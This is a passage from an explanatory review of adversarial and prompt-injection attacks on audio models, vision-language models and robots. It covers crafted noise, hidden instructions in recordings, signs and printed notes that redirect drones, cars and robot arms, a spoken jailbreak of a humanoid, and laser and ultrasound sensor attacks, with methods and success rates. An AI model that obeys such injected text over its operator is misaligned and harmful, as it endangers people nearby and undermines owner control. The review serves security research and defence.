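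Drowning out the microphone could have the same effect, but it would leave a loud noise in the recording. Here the recording contains a brief hiss followed by a clear "stop", but the log has only an empty line, as if nobody had spoken.

Raina and colleagues joined the clip to the speech digitally, so they did not test whether it still works when played through a loudspeaker in a room. An attacker would also have to play it just before the shout, which is hard to time because emergencies are unpredictable.

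### Noise played at an audio language model

Audio language models have no separate speech recogniser to silence, and they can act on the audio they receive. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland studied one such model, the openly available Qwen2-Audio, in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026), which they presented at the 2026 European meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL). They had full access to the model's internals and made bursts of noise lasting two or four seconds.

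The researchers chose three sentences for the model to produce: a phrase that wakes an assistant, an order to delete the user's calendar events, and an order to send money. When they gave the model the noise as a file, with no other input, it wrote the chosen sentence in all ten runs of every setting. The model only wrote the sentence; the researchers had not connected it to a calendar or bank account. They note that a real assistant may have a separate detector for its wake phrase or ask for a password before sending money.

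To test the noise through the air, the researchers played it on a laptop, recorded it with a phone, and gave the recording to the model. Noise made without simulated distortion never worked, and neither did two of the versions made with some. Another version worked 70% of the time, and the one made with the fullest set of distortions worked every time. Even when instructed to ignore background noise, the model produced the wake phrase in every run.

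These percentages are based on ten runs of the model, whose output varies slightly by chance, not on tests in ten rooms or with ten phones. The paper does not give the distance between the laptop and the phone. Its follow-up tests on recorded sound used the wake phrase, so the evidence from sound played through the air is stronger for waking an assistant than for giving it commands.

The recorded noise was also easy to disrupt. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% stopped the attack, though the original file still worked after the same change. Compressing the recording with a neural audio codec stopped the attack at every setting, while noise reduction stopped it only at full strength. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such processing could include it in the simulation.

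They also tested noise meant only to make the model misinterpret the user's speech. This attack targets only the part of the model that converts sound into an internal representation, and makes that representation as different as possible from the one for clean speech. They added the noise to 2,000 short speech clips and compared the model's transcripts with those for the clean clips. The crafted noise caused a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. When both were reduced to a tenth of that level, the rates were 28% and 21%.

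A second measure, perplexity, is how uncertain a model is about its output, where 1 means it was sure of every piece of text. The average was 1.16 for clean speech, 1.35 with the louder random noise and 10.26 with the crafted noise. In one case, a model transcribed the clean speech as "A man on the well" and the same speech with crafted noise as "Easier said than done."

In over-the-air tests with 25 recorded sentences and four runs of each, average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with crafted noise, though results varied widely between clips. A robot attacked this way would mainly fail at its tasks, since the attacker does not choose the replacement sentence. The robot may also act on a fluent but wrong transcript without asking the user to repeat the order, which makes such a transcript worse in that respect than an empty one.

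### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) examines a different situation, in which a user gives an assistant a recording, such as a meeting or a song from the internet, and asks for a transcript or a summary. An attacker has already altered the recording, and the user must not notice anything odd. The attacker knows the model's internals but cannot see or change the user's request. A household robot could face this attack if it fetched a cooking video to follow a recipe.

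This is prompt injection, because the model takes instructions from material it should only analyse. The attacker could mix spoken words into the recording, but the user would hear them. Chen and colleagues instead altered the sound to make the model begin its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, and then continue as if the user had asked for it.

Because the user's request is unknown, they averaged the loss over 100 sample requests, much as Qin and colleagues averaged over rooms. They also pushed the model to give more weight to the recording and less to the user's words. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, recordings made for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, while recordings made for many requests worked on more than 77%.

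The researchers tested 13 models. The average success rate on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The misbehaviours included claiming that the audio was empty, refusing to help, giving false information and passing on a malicious link. Three of the models could use software tools, and the altered recordings made them run searches, download files and email calendar entries to a stranger.

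Two models did better than the rest. SpeechGPT misbehaved in only 15% to 42% of trials, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its small vocabulary for sound. It sorts all audio into 1,000 types of token, while two similar models have more than 16,300, so small changes to the audio have fewer ways to alter its input. Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar theft only 59% of the time, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. A robot that asks for confirmation before it unlocks a door would have the same advantage, unless the recording could also supply the answer.

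The method hides the change by making it resemble natural echo. The paper's claim that the result is imperceptible is based on computed measures of sound quality, with no listening tests. The altered audio was also compared with a copy of the recording that already had echo added, so someone who knows the original might notice that the altered version sounds as if it came from another room. With 15 altered seconds in a one-minute clip, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in making the smallest model act as if it could not process the audio, but this fell to 58% in a ten-minute clip.

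Warning the model about such attacks had little effect on most misbehaviours. When asked to check its own answers, a model recognised only 28% of the injected ones. A detector based on how the model divided its attention between the recording and the request caught 93%, but only 69% once the attacker adapted.

### Which results carry over to other models?

The five main studies all relied on white-box access to make the sound. They differ in what happened when the sound was used outside the conditions it was made for.

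| Study | On a model it was not made for | Through the air |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Not tested | Failed |
| Qin and colleagues | Not tested | Worked in simulated rooms only |
| Raina and colleagues | 0% between sizes of Whisper, with a few exceptions for clips made on several sizes | Not tested |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Not tested | Worked from a laptop to a phone |
| Chen and colleagues | Partly worked on commercial relatives of the open models | Not tested |

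Raina and colleagues explain the zero transfer between models by comparing how the different sizes of Whisper represent words. A real word such as "zoo" has a sound, so every model has to learn roughly the same sound for it. The end marker has no sound in any recording, so each model ends up with its own accidental equivalent, and a clip that imitates one model's equivalent does not work on the others.

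Chen and colleagues had more success with three commercial voice agents. They submitted recordings that had already worked on open models to the companies' services. On the two agents closest to those open models, one from Microsoft and one from Mistral, the recordings worked 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. Success fell to between 14% and 65% on a larger Mistral agent, which combined the same audio component with a different language model. Attempts to trigger tool misuse worked 41% of the time. Because the researchers tested only recordings that had already worked on open models, an attacker starting from scratch would do worse.

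These agents all used the same audio component as the model that generated the sound, or a closely related one. This is more encouraging for robot makers with their own audio models than for the many that build on public ones.

Some early attacks needed less knowledge of the target model. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, made a speech classifier give a chosen wrong answer 87% of the time without access to its internals. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which shares a main title with Carlini and Wagner's paper, describes a mask computed from the recording that spoiled the transcripts of five recognisers, while people could still make out the words. Spoiling a transcript is easier than producing a chosen one, and such attacks plausibly transfer better between models.

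None of these experiments involved a robot, and none played a sound through the air to a model it was not made for. Someone attacking an unfamiliar robot in a kitchen would need the sound to work both through the air and on a different model.

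## Can a robot be taken over by words it overhears or reads?

The attacks on audio models described so far use sounds that a model interprets differently from people. An attacker can also use ordinary language, a method called prompt injection. The robot may understand every word correctly, but its language model can't reliably tell who is entitled to give it orders.

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens. In a robot, software assembles this sequence from the developer's standing rules, the user's request, and whatever the robot has heard or read around it. The model then calculates

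p(output | rules, request, surroundings)

A robot's language model receives a word from the television as the same kind of input as a word from the owner. Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train models to give priority to the rules and the owner's request. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples. By contrast, well-written banking software never treats the contents of the payment reference box as a command, so typing "transfer all funds" there moves no money.

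A robot can't ignore everything that doesn't come from its owner. If the owner asks for breakfast and a note on the fridge says the eggs have gone off, the owner would want the robot to take the note into account. But a visitor could write the same note as a prank, so the robot needs something besides the wording to judge whether to trust it. Speech has a similar problem, because a plain transcript doesn't show whether a sentence came from the owner or the radio.

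Researchers call prompt injection indirect when the instruction comes from somewhere other than the user's request. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) uses the term "environmental indirect prompt injection" for attacks through text on signs, posters and other objects. According to *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), earlier attacks such as RoboPAIR and BadRobot helped establish that robots inherit the weaknesses of the language and vision models that control them.

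### A robot dog that took orders from its surroundings

In August 2026, a security group called BT6 presented "Kinetic Prompt Injection" at the Black Hat USA conference. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the group used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models. The attacks reached the robot only through its camera and microphone. BT6 did not have to break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware (the robot's built-in software).

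In one demonstration, the microphone picked up phrases spoken nearby, which became part of the model's context. The system could then choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another, a QR code contained an instruction to find a person wearing a certain kind of shoe, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

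BT6 divides the failures into three classes:

- An outside instruction makes the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or its safety requirements.
- Context created by the attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier.

The third class could be dangerous even if the attacker never asks for a harmful movement. For example, if an earlier remark has led the model to treat "stop" as part of a game, the operator may be unable to stop the robot by voice when someone walks in front of it.

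These were demonstrations, and Antipov gives no success rates, number of trials or distances. The before-and-after comparison suggests that the words changed the robot's behaviour, but doesn't show how often they would do so again. Antipov also doesn't say what standing rules BT6 had given the model, which matters because a planner told to respond to anyone in the room is easier to redirect than one told to obey only its operator. He says in his headline that the robot dog attacked a person, but in the article he describes only the instruction and the change in behaviour, and doesn't mention an injury.

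The effect of a false instruction also depends on which actions the planner can take. BT6 found a skill called "attack_people" in the Go2's firmware, along with a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. We can't tell from the name alone what the skill does, but if a planner can use such functions, someone who redirects the planner may be able to use them too. BT6 also reported ordinary software vulnerabilities in the robot's wireless connections and updates.

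### What one spoken sentence did to a humanoid

In late 2025, researchers from the Chinese security group DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command to corrupt* (2025) reports that they gained control with a spoken command and then used the robot to infect others. From this report and OODA Loop's headline, *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, a reader could easily conclude that the spoken command alone accomplished the whole attack.

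In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a summary of their later talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe several separate weaknesses. They report that a single sentence, spoken or typed, got the robot's built-in language-model agent to bypass its restrictions. From there, they ran their own code with root privileges, which give unrestricted control of a computer.

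A language model only produces text. For that text to take over a robot, other software has to pass it to a program that acts on it and let the resulting code run with root privileges. The sentence started the attack, but full control also depended on how Unitree had connected the agent to the rest of the robot.

Qu and colleagues say that combining the attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service gave them a path to complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker. They also found ways for a nearby attacker to hijack a robot without any spoken command, through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or LoRa, a low-power radio link. Winsome Marketing, a marketing site and therefore a weak source for technical details, reports that the infection passed over short-range wireless to a second robot that had no network connection.

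Each of these weaknesses needs a separate fix. If Unitree trained the agent to refuse the sentence, the cloud and radio flaws would remain. If it stopped the agent from running code, the sentence could at most make the robot misuse movements the agent can already use, though a humanoid can hurt someone with an ordinary arm movement. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) describes more recent flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid. These are also ordinary software vulnerabilities, although one involves a component called "chat_go".

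The DARKNAVY attack is also an imperfect example of overhearing, because the researchers seem to have given the robot a command directly, as a user would. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's words reach the model while it is working for somebody else. The difference is small if the robot accepts commands from any voice.

### Signs that redirect a car or a drone

Researchers have measured attacks with written text more thoroughly than attacks with speech. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to redirect drones and cars controlled by vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. They assume an attacker who can place a sign in the camera's view but can't touch the vehicle or alter its software.

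The method is black-box, but the attacker still needs considerable knowledge, including the vehicle's task and the standing instructions given to the model, and has to be able to test the model in advance. The search looks for the sign that works in the largest number of images:

maximise over signs π: Σᵢ 1[f(p, Iᵢ with π) = yᵢ]

Here Iᵢ is one of the images, p is the model's instructions, f is the model's answer, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. If one sign produces the desired answer in 6 of 20 images and another does so in 15, the search ranks the second higher. Testing each sign on many images matters because the attacker can't know exactly where the vehicle will be when its camera captures the sign.

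The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose weights are public. In the first three tests below, they digitally inserted the signs into images they had not used in the search. In the last two, they photographed printed signs with a small robot car's camera. Each figure is the share of cases where the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
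|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone selects a crowded roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies a civilian car as a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car's model selects the attacker's driving command | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

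In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer about a third of the time even without a sign, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition.

In the robot-car tests, a second small car blocked the way, and the correct command was to stop. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. They scored the model's answers to photographs, so the 87.8% is the share of answers telling the car to proceed, not the share of runs that ended in a crash. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but ended by citing the sign as an indication that it was safe to proceed.

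In a separate simulation, the drone acted on the model's decisions and had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers added a sign to the debris-covered roof that said it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Every run used the same flight path and the same two roofs, so we can't tell how well the attack would work elsewhere.

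That sign gave the drone false information about the roof rather than a direct order. A human pilot might also believe such a sign, though probably not with debris in plain view. The sign on the civilian car was also a false label. These cases fit the definition of prompt injection only loosely, because the model may be relying on false information about its surroundings rather than treating the attacker as its user. Training a model to refuse commands from strangers might not help in such cases.

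A sign's appearance also mattered. In the landing test, on images used in the search, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded with GPT-4o 25.5% of the time. Choosing the colours as well raised this to 72.8%, while well-chosen colours with poor wording succeeded only 6.3% of the time. If the model responded only to the meaning of the words, the colours of a readable sign should make little difference. This suggests that the signs partly exploit the same sort of weakness in perception as an altered recording, though some colours may simply be easier for the model to read.

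In other examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English redirected the driving model. A passer-by who doesn't know the language might not realise what such a sign is for.

Text can also make a robot fail by slowing it down rather than dictating its next action. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A slow answer may only delay a delivery, but it could cause a crash if the model controls a moving vehicle.

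Removing all text from the camera image would block malicious written instructions, but also useful ones. In their conference slides on *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out that vehicles need to read stop signs and that some legitimate signs move. A car should usually obey a sign held up by a road worker, even if it doesn't recognize the worker.

### Printed notes beside a robot arm

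Samarakoon and colleagues, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tested plainer notes that they had not optimised for any model. They photographed a robot's workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table. The model received the photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. It returned a plan, but the robot arm never moved.

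The study tested three models with three table arrangements, three commands and 21 notes, running each combination ten times for a total of 5,670 trials. A trial was a success only if the model chose what the attacker wanted, so unrelated mistakes didn't count. One note, a harmless control that read "Have a nice day!", never produced an attacker's outcome. The other 20 notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

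These averages hide large differences between kinds of note. The ranges below cover the three commands.

| What the note does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a place as the destination for items | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| States a different sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Claims to be a system, operator or safety notice | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
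| Contradicts the command | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |

A more detailed command sometimes made the robot more vulnerable. Notes containing a sorting rule never worked when the user had only named a destination, but they began to work when the user's command included a different sorting rule, perhaps because the model then received two competing rules.

The notes that claimed authority were the most effective, and some of them would be reasonable to follow if they were real. A warehouse worker who saw a notice that a basket was out of use would probably choose another or ask a supervisor. The models couldn't ask, because the test required them to return a plan immediately. The results therefore show how easily a note can redirect a planner, but not that ignoring the note is always the best response.

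In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. The explanations suggest that the models had read the note, but the required answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket. Since these models write one token at a time, the stated reason may be an after-the-fact justification of the choice.

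The researchers also argue that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid little attention to the notes, and that a more noticeable note might work. In support of this, Qwen's explanation didn't mention the note in about 80% of the failed attacks. But inattention can't be the only reason, because in the other 20.2%, or about 345 trials, Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it, compared with only 90 trials in which it followed one.

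Three simple defences helped. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack's success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Having the same model check the plan in a separate call reduced the rates to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero respectively. Covering all detected text before the model received the image stopped every attack, but it would also hide text a robot may need to read, such as medicine labels.

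Both this study and *CHAI* tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so their success rates may not apply to the models that companies now put in robots. BT6 used much newer models, but Antipov's account gives no rates for comparison.

### Labels and speech in a simulated robot

Many robots use ROS 2, open-source software that passes messages between sensors, planners and motors. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested prompt injection on a simulated wheeled robot built with ROS 2. The robot read an instruction from a label and passed the text to a language model, which chose whether to drive to zone A or zone B. The attacker tried to make a robot meant for zone A go to zone B.

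Dorzhiev tried three kinds of text on five models, running each combination 100 times. One directly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, while the other two imitated the formatting that developers use to separate parts of a model's input. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n-E4B followed all three every time. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B always resisted the direct request but always followed the two with imitated formatting. Size did not predict which models would resist, though the models also differed in family and training.

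DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three texts in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. In 15% of the runs with the third text, the model's service didn't answer in time, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. With only five runs, the same attack had appeared to work every time, which is a good reason to be cautious about demonstrations with few trials.

The robot's design made these attacks easier. It took its legitimate destination from the same label that carried the attacker's text, so the model couldn't compare the label with a separate request from the user. If a person wrote "zone A" and then corrected it to "zone B", the robot would be right to go to zone B. A high success rate here is partly due to letting anyone who can write on a label give the robot orders.

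For the speech test, Dorzhiev made synthetic recordings of the three texts and transcribed each once with the speech recogniser Whisper. DeepSeek received each transcript 30 times and followed it in 100%, 100% and 96.7% of runs; the one failure was another timeout. Whisper badly garbled the third text and lost its special formatting, but the model could still work out the destination. Each set of 30 runs reused a single transcript, so the results measure how consistently the model responds, not how often a robot would correctly hear the words across a noisy room.

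A third test used false lidar readings. The robot's software turned these readings into a written description of nearby obstacles and gave it to the language model. DeepSeek turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs, including 30 in which the description listed the way ahead as clear and every other direction as blocked.

This attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same access would let the attacker command the motors directly. False obstacles would be harder to notice afterwards, because the robot would appear in the log to have stopped for a good reason.

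## What happens when a sensor attack reaches a model that moves an arm?

Most of the ultrasound and laser experiments on phones and speakers ended with a false reading or a false command. Lu and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured what such inputs do to a robot's movements. Their study, *Phantom Menace*, appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones against four VLAs, first in simulation and then on a Franka Panda robot arm.

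OpenVLA is an openly available model that works from a single camera. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version that also receives images from a camera on the gripper and readings of the arm's position. The other two VLAs are pi0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and a variant called pi0-fast.

### From a real signal to a simulation and back

Attacking a real arm thousands of times would take too much time and equipment. The team therefore recorded what a sensor puts out under attack, reproduced the effect in a simulator, searched there for effective attack settings, and then used those settings on the real arm. For laser blinding, they shone a laser into a camera, kept the resulting picture and blended it into the simulated images:

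attacked image = (1 − α) × original image + α × laser pattern

They set α to 0.1 for a weak attack, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. If two neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by 140 and the laser pattern is equally bright over both, the difference shrinks to 14 at α = 0.9, so the outline of an object almost disappears.

The researchers also recorded the patterns for an attack that projects a false image into the scene. They followed earlier papers to simulate the other four camera attacks: coloured stripes from a flickering laser, stripes from electromagnetic interference, an image cut and wrongly joined by the same kind of interference, and blur from ultrasound that disturbs the camera's stabiliser.

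For the microphone attacks, Lu and colleagues describe recording the response to ultrasonic noise and injected speech, but the simulator settings they give are changes to text. To simulate blocking the user's voice, they replaced the instruction with "None". To simulate spoofing it, they kept the instruction and added a sentence telling the robot to ignore that instruction and stay still. In the spoofing simulation, they therefore assumed that the false speech had passed through the microphone and speech recogniser intact.

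The simulated tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot arms. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the objects stay the same but their positions change. In Object, the arm has to fetch different objects. Goal has one scene with ten possible goals, and Long has tasks with several steps.

### What the camera attacks did in simulation

The worst attacks removed visual information that the model needed. Strong laser blinding reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell from 98.4% to 5.6% on the Object suite but was 87.8% on Spatial. Even the weakest ultrasound blur left OpenVLA at 10.6% or less, while OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 89.6% or more. Under the strongest blur, pi0 completed 83.4% of the Object tasks, compared with 9.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

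Attacks that left the scene readable did much less damage to the three newer models. The strongest electromagnetic stripes never lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance by more than 4.3 percentage points.

Differences of a point or two in these results mean little. Lu and colleagues may have reused published success rates for the models without an attack instead of measuring them, because their figures match, to the decimal, those in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). Repeated runs also vary. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two runs of OpenVLA-OFT from the same 500 starting states had different outcomes in 4% of the trials.

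### Blocking the voice and faking it

The two voice attacks had almost opposite effects on the four models. The table gives the simulated task success rates, in per cent.

| Model and condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 |
| OpenVLA, voice blocked | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA, voice spoofed | 52.2 | 77.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
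| OpenVLA-OFT, no attack | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, voice blocked | 61.2 | 97.6 | 10.2 | 80.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, voice spoofed | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pi0, no attack | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| pi0, voice blocked | 27.6 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 14.4 |
| pi0, voice spoofed | 91.6 | 90.2 | 56.7 | 74.8 |
| pi0-fast, no attack | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| pi0-fast, voice blocked | 65.2 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
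| pi0-fast, voice spoofed | 98.2 | 98.0 | 81.4 | 64.4 |

Blocking the voice greatly reduced performance on Goal because only the instruction distinguishes its ten tasks. On the other suites, a model can often work out the task from the scene, as OpenVLA-OFT did on Object.

Studies that weren't about attacks have found similar results. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions in *When Vision Overrides Language*, pi0's success rates were within 1.2 points of those above on every suite. OpenVLA-OFT's results were also similar, except on Spatial, where it scored 83.2% instead of 61.2%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 61% to 64% on Spatial with unreadable instructions, so the model may have treated "None" as a meaningless instruction rather than a missing one. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed instructions on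 Object, but it reports a large drop only on Long.

### Ten trials on a real arm

For the physical tests, the researchers fine-tuned each VLA on one hour of remote-controlled demonstrations of picking up and placing a block. The arm had one camera facing the table, another on the gripper, and a microphone connected to the speech recogniser Whisper. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

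| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic cut in the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voice blocked | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Voice spoofed | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

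Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between these results and the simulation, but this holds only for the voice attacks, where the same models resisted or failed in both. Under the strongest projected image in simulation, pi0 still succeeded at least 92.2% of the time on three suites and 77.0% on Long. On the arm, pi0 succeeded in one of ten trials. Either the real signals did more harm than the simulated ones, or models with only an hour of practice at their task were easier to disrupt. The study does not separate these explanations, so the simulation may underestimate what a camera attack can do to a real robot.

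Ten trials are enough to establish the largest effects. Spoofing reduced OpenVLA-OFT from eight successes to none, and a model that still succeeded 80% of the time would almost never fail ten times in a row. Smaller differences are unreliable because nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98% (95% confidence interval). We can't tell whether spoofing harmed pi0, which went from ten successes to nine, or OpenVLA, which went from five to three.

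A failed trial is also weak evidence of danger. Lu and colleagues saw the gripper open and drop its object, the arm or gripper hit things, and the arm pick up the wrong object or move erratically. All of these except perhaps picking up the wrong object could hurt someone nearby, but the researchers don't report how often each happened. The only spoofed sentence they give is a request to stay still, so the study doesn't show that a fake voice can make the arm carry out a different task.

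### Does better instruction-following make a robot easier to spoof?

Lu and colleagues argue that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are more vulnerable to false orders because they are built on language models. They say OpenVLA-OFT was affected most because it has an extra component, FiLM, which uses the instruction to adjust how the model processes images. They also suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have memorised which actions go with which scenes and instructions, and so could finish their tasks under attack.

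There is a sound idea behind this. Fang and colleagues describe a VLA's choice of action a, given camera images O and an instruction s, as roughly

P(a | O, s) ∝ P(a | O) × P(s | a, O)

The first factor is how likely the action is from the scene alone, and the second is how well it fits the instruction. Suppose that, from the scene alone, the model assigns a probability of 90% to "pick up the block" and 10% to "stay still", and a false voice says to stay still. If the model scores staying still as a 99 times better fit for that command than picking up the block, the probability of staying still rises to 92%. If it scores staying still as only twice as good a fit, the probability rises to just 18%, so a model that gives little weight to language is harder to redirect with words.

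OpenVLA-OFT does not seem to be the model that follows language most closely. Fang and colleagues gave vision-language-action models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the instruction in only 4.7% of trials, compared with 28.8% for pi0. In 78.6% of trials, OpenVLA-OFT instead completed the task it had learned for that scene.

Li and colleagues gave models the instruction for a different task and calculated what share of their success depended on the right one:

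language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

Base OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of Spatial trials with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its language share was 97%. Its share was at least that high on every suite, while OpenVLA-OFT's was 100% on Goal but only 2% on Object. The Object results are evidence against the idea that dependence on language makes a model easy to spoof, because OpenVLA kept 77.6% under attack while OpenVLA-OFT, which depended on language far less there, fell to zero.

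The two technical explanations are weak as well. According to *ROCKET* (2026), pi0 also contains a language model, based on Google's Gemma, so that can't explain the difference between the two pairs. Kim and colleagues, who developed OpenVLA-OFT, used FiLM only on a real two-armed robot, not on LIBERO. The attack study's clean scores match those of the version without FiLM, so FiLM probably played no part in the simulated results.

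The one added sentence may have stopped OpenVLA-OFT because the model followed it as an instruction, or because the unfamiliar text disrupted the model. Unfamiliar text could be enough to explain the failure on Goal. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested the model with instructions translated into nine languages, and its success rate on Goal fell to between 6% and 15%. On Object, it still succeeded 73% to 98% of the time with the translations, and Li and colleagues measured 96% with the wrong object's name, so something more specific than odd wording must have reduced its success rate there to zero.

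The model may have obeyed the added sentence, or it may have struggled with a longer, two-part instruction. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, as would checking whether the arm stayed still, but Lu and colleagues report neither.

Pi0 also probably did not resist by relying on the scene. With the voice blocked, it failed all ten trials on the arm and most of those in simulation, so it needed an instruction. The simulated spoofing test kept the user's words and added the attacker's after them, and pi0 may have responded to the familiar part. This would fit the suggestion in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) that VLAs may depend on visual habits or familiar instruction patterns instead of meaning. If so, pi0 would be more vulnerable to an attacker who replaced the user's words. Lu and colleagues mention that attackers can do this,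 but in simulation they tested only an added sentence.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that better instruction-following made these models easier to spoof, though it probably would have that effect on a model that understood and carried out any spoken order. When Kim and colleagues removed FiLM from their two-armed robot, its language-following fell to 33%, the rate expected from random choice. Playing the same false commands to that robot with and without FiLM would directly test whether following instructions better makes it easier to spoof.

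Ignoring language would be a poor defence because the robot would ignore its owner too. If the owner asked for a different cup, it might bring the usual one. A model can become less sensitive to wording without becoming less attentive to instructions. Rewording the instructions cut base OpenVLA's success on Spatial by 38 points. After Li and colleagues trained it further on reworded instructions, it did as well with reworded instructions as with the originals, and its language share was still 97%. They did not test it against malicious commands.

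All four VLAs in the attack study received text from a speech recogniser. Nan and colleagues' model converts speech directly into 32 tokens for the VLA, so adding a sentence to the text can't show how a robot using that model would respond to an injected voice.

### Training on attacked images

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They trained each VLA on ordinary data, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained simulated camera attacks of random type and strength.

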